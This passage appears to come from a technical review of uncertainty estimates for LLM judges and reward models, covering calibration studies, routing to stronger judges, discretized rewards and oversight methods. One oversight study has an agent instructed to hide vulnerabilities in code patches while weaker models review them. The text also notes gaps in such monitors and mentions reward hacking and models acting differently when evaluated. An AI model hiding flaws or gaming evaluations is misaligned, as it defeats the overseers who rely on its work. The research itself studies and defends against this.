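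The verdict token's probability is harder to interpret when the judge reasons first. Suppose a judge's reasoning favors response A 70% of the time and response B 30% of the time, and the judge then gives the matching verdict with 99% probability. The token probability suggests near certainty every time, although the judge chooses A only about 70% of the time.

Repeating the judgment shows this spread. The model, prompt and responses stay the same, so the variation comes entirely from random sampling of words. Averaging enough judgments removes this noise, but a judge that lacks a relevant fact can still give the same wrong verdict every time. A wide spread may hint at missing knowledge, because the reasoning then includes guesses, but a narrow spread doesn't rule it out.

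Developers can also reword the instructions or swap the order of the responses. If the judge's log-odds in favor of the response shown first are $d+b$ in one order and $-d+b$ in the other, then $b$ is a bias toward whichever response comes first. Half the difference between the two values is $d$, so judging in both orders cancels the bias. If the preferred response changes with the order, $b$ is larger in magnitude than $d$. Such a change is better evidence of missing knowledge than random spread is, but swapping doesn't reveal biases that are independent of order, such as a preference for long answers.

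The judge can also state its confidence in words or as a number. The model generates this statement like any other text, and it is accurate only if training happened to make it accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

None of these signals reliably separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

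### The missing training set

Computing an influence function requires a defined set of training examples and a loss that training minimized over them. A prompted judge has no defined set of training judgments. Its verdicts depend on a large body of pretraining text, several later stages of training with different objectives, and the prompt.

Researchers could in principle trace a verdict to pretraining documents. The resulting variance would describe how the verdict might change with a different sample of books and web pages, but not whether it agrees with human raters. Rewriting one sentence of the rubric can also change a verdict without changing the model's parameters, and the formula has no term for that. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so changing the weight of one early example would also change the later examples.

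When developers fine-tune a judge on labeled judgments, at least that stage of training has a defined dataset, and calibration tends to improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a loss such as cross-entropy encourages calibrated probabilities when developers train on the labels they want to predict. A general-purpose model that is only prompted to act as a judge doesn't get this benefit. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a classifier to decide whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer. The classifier's raw probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and dividing its log-odds by 1.75, which lowers a probability of 95% to 84%, made the calibration nearly perfect.

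### Tests of judge confidence

Lail (2026), *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested a judge model's stated confidence on a task where the true probabilities were known exactly. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. Lail measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2.

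| Information in the description | Error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge reported its highest confidence when it had no information and low confidence when its predictions were almost exact. Across individual dice, its errors were slightly larger when its confidence was higher. With no information, equal odds is the best guess, so the high confidence may reflect the choice of that guess rather than its accuracy. A developer who sent low-confidence cases to experts would have done no better than one who picked cases at random.

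Lail's alternative counts the judge's prediction as a set number of human labels, then adds the real labels. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge predicts an even split, and its prediction counts as five labels. With no human labels, the estimated share of people choosing the first answer is 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 45 human labels that also split evenly, the estimate stays at 50%, but the standard deviation falls to 7 points. The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them would give both the same priority for labeling, even though the first case needs labels more.

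A regression on existing labels determines how many labels each prediction is worth, using features such as the item's similarity to items people have labeled. In the dice experiment, the resulting estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's true randomness, which stood in for disagreement among raters.

Lail then used ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, and applied each method to choose a tenth of the pairs to send for more labels. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression had given nearly every prediction the same weight, equal to about five labels, so most of the benefit came from counting labels. The experiment supports separating the two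 kinds of uncertainty, but gives little evidence that the method can detect the items on which the judge's epistemic uncertainty is highest.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. When GPT-5 compared two responses, its stated probability that response A was better had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities. The contrast with Lail's result may arise partly because asking for the probability of one specific event is clearer than asking for a general confidence rating.

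Landesberg's main experiment shows how a judge's format can create false uncertainty. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of comparisons were ties. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would give. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, which is what matters for selection.

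Many of the ties came from the scoring format rather than an inability to tell the responses apart. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut the tie rate from 60% to 4%. When separate scores tied but the reference favored one response, direct comparison produced a verdict 98% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Treating every tied score as uncertain would therefore have discarded a lot of usable information.

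Developers can also use an uncertainty signal only to decide when the judge should abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that uses human-labeled examples to set an uncertainty threshold. Above the threshold, the judge searches the web, then abstains if it is still uncertain. With high probability over the choice of calibration examples, the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee requires calibration examples drawn independently from the same distribution as later cases, so policy training undermines it, as it does conformal intervals. Searching also helps because it can supply missing knowledge that repeated sampling can't.

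### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A reasoning judge is often more accurate than a reward model but much slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by sending the judge only the comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain.

Their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 preference pairs, reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. This avoids the arbitrary constant in individual scores. They estimate uncertainty with a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, which limits how much certain layers can distort the distances between inputs. Unfamiliar comparisons are then more likely to stay far from the training data in the model's features, which reduces the risk of feature collapse. With $\phi$ for the features of a comparison, the uncertainty is

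$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the inverse Hessian of a Bayesian linear head on these features, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The uncertainty depends on how well the training data cover a comparison, not on how close the predicted probability is to 50%, so a close comparison alone doesn't make the system call the judge.

If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judges whether one response is better or the two are tied. The system converts a preference into a large reward difference and a tie into zero. Policy training then averages each response's reward differences from the other responses to the same prompt. The system doesn't account for the judge's own uncertainty, so it gives wrong verdicts full weight. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating that uncertainty in future work.

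They compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
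| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RM-Bench, sending the judge 44% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, captured 69% of the gain from judging all of them, compared with 45% when the same share was chosen at random. Uncertain comparisons also took longer to judge. The evaluation took 518 seconds without the judge and 5,642 seconds with every comparison judged. With 44% judged, it took 3,007 seconds when they were chosen by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds when they were chosen at random. Interpolating between the random results suggests that the advantage of choosing by uncertainty shrinks from 4.8 points to about 3.4 when both methods get the same time.

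The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts, drawing four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it handled a random 17.5%. But the win rate fell to 26.5% when the judge handled a random 6.4%, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Variation between training runs may therefore be as large as the gain from routing. There is strong evidence on these benchmarks that uncertainty identifies unreliable comparisons, but still only weak evidence that routing them to a judge improves the policy.

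### Merging scores that are nearly equal

Reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, and a policy can be trained to favor whatever raises the score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, because Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. A widely used reward model scored these answers −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

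Their method replaces the scores for a group of responses with a few integer levels. It runs the reward model four times with 2% dropout and treats the spread as the standard deviation of each score. If two scores have means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability that they differ by less than a tolerance $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

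where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method groups responses so that this probability exceeds a limit $p^*$ for every pair in a group. All responses in a group get the same reward, and groups with higher average scores get higher rewards.

In these experiments, greater uncertainty in the scores could keep responses in separate groups but could not merge them. Suppose two scores differ by 7, with $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$, the settings for two of the four reward models tested. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the true difference is within $\Delta$ is 86%, so the responses can share a group. If each has a standard deviation of 4, the probability is 70% and they can't. When scores differ by more than $\Delta$, the probability never exceeds 50%, and every experiment required at least 60%. Responses can therefore be merged only if their scores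 fall within the fixed tolerance, which fits the finding that more dropout samples did not improve results. A cautious method would do the opposite and ignore larger differences when the scores are less certain.

Discretization made the reward models less sensitive to irrelevant differences. On a benchmark with several correct answers per prompt, one model, GRM, treated 79% of pairs of equally good answers as equal, up from 41%. But the share of good answers it scored clearly above bad ones fell from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, the first share rose from 42% to 53% and the second fell from 99% to 97%.

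Viswanathan and colleagues also built a reward model that rewarded both following instructions correctly and using words such as "possibly". Training on its raw scores produced policies that hedged constantly and followed instructions less well, while training on the discretized scores largely avoided this. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against four existing reward models, with two KL coefficients and three seeds each. Discretization improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and increased average training time by 15%.

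In some cases, a stronger KL penalty achieved much of the benefit of discretization. With the reward model GRM and a KL coefficient of 0.01, discretization raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 39.5% to 45.9%. With a coefficient of 0.05, the raw scores gave 48.5% and the discretized ones 49.0%. For another reward model, ArmoRM, the higher coefficient didn't help, and discretization raised average accuracy from 20.8% to 45.1%. But one discretized run with Skywork V2 collapsed, which lowered the average for that setting from 51.6% to 33.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant regressions, though with only three seeds they had little power to detect one.

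### Adjusting caution from observed harm

Most cautious rewards need a penalty strength, which developers usually set by experiment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while a system is in use. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among an agent's proposed actions rather than training the agent.

Each action $a$ has a utility $U(a)$ and scores $q_i(a)$ from several overseers, which can be weaker language models. The agent also has a safe baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. The method picks the action with the highest value of

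$$U(a)-\lambda_t\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|$$

The sum grows as the overseers' scores for an action get further from their scores for the baseline. Because it uses absolute differences, it also penalizes actions the overseers rate as better than the baseline.

After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty strength:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

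where $\alpha$ is the target loss rate and $\eta$ the step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore offset one harmful one, which is a rate of 5%.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. Above some value $\bar\lambda$, the penalty always outweighs the extra utility, so the agent takes the baseline action and the loss is zero. This means that $\lambda$ can never rise above $\bar\lambda+\eta$, which limits the total loss. After $T$ actions, the average loss is at most

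$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and $\lambda$ starts at zero, the bound after 300 actions is 3.7 percentage points above the target. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, so unlike ordinary conformal guarantees, it still applies when the distribution changes.

It does require other strong assumptions. The baseline must never cause a loss, the sets of situations and actions must be finite, and the overseers must give every other action a nonzero penalty. If they score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no value of $\lambda$ will block that action. The system must also observe the loss after each action, although Overman and Bayati extend the result to observations with random errors that average zero and to limited delays. In reward model training, developers usually can't observe the true loss.

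In one test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches.

| Target rate of vulnerable patches | Actual rate | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
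| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The close match to the targets mainly confirms that the update rule works, and is weak evidence that the overseers can find vulnerabilities. Using the unrestricted agent on a random 9% of issues and the baseline on the rest would also give a 5% rate of vulnerable patches and would solve about 13.5% of issues, so the overseers add less than one percentage point to the share of issues solved at that target. However, choosing the 9% requires knowing the unrestricted agent's failure rate in advance, whereas the update rule adapts to it.

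The overseers helped more in a text-based game that tracks ethical violations. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the agent's average reward did not fall. A language model counted the violations, so the guarantee covered only the violations it detected. Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

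### Public disclosures

Researchers proposed uncertainty estimates for reward models well before language models became common graders. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists them as a desirable feature for choosing what to ask people and for deciding when an agent should defer to a human or avoid risks. It also warns that deep learning methods of the time could not reliably handle unfamiliar situations.

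Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that a judge needs to recognize when to ask for stronger oversight, because it will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees. The paper considers ensembles and Bayesian methods hard to scale to language models, and points to stated uncertainty, consistency across altered outputs, and classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. It adds that a misaligned policy might behave differently because it is being evaluated, which violates the usual assumption of a stable environment. The paper describes itself as a research agenda, so it is evidence of what the company wants to develop, not of what its production models use.

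The relevant methods described in training reports don't estimate uncertainty. For its first Gemma models, Google trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human preferences. According to *Gemma* (2024), a larger model also compared the trained policies with baselines, to help tune training settings and reduce reward hacking. This comparison independently checks the finished policy but doesn't estimate the uncertainty of individual scores. For Gemma 3, Google reports using reward models with averaged weights. Averaging merges several networks into one, which can reduce errors they don't share, but the merged network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between networks to measure.

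The UK AI Security Institute's priorities are also research aims. AISI's *Learning Theory* includes influence functions as a way to trace a model's properties to groups of training data, but not as a way to estimate uncertainty in rewards. Several of its open questions do concern caution:

- If data can't identify the true reward, can researchers find upper and lower limits tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions?
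- Under what conditions is a learned reward model calibrated to a true reward that nobody observes directly?
- Can an overseer abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee good overall performance?
- Do sudden differences between two reward models trained on separate features predict reward hacking?

In its separate priorities for reward model training, AISI calls for tests with deliberately flawed reward models and for tools that detect when a reward model's judgments conflict with held-out evaluations. It doesn't name uncertainty estimation there.

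There appears to be no public account of a developer training a production language model with rewards lowered by an uncertainty estimate, from influence functions or any other method. Developers publish few details about their graders, so some may use such methods without disclosing them.
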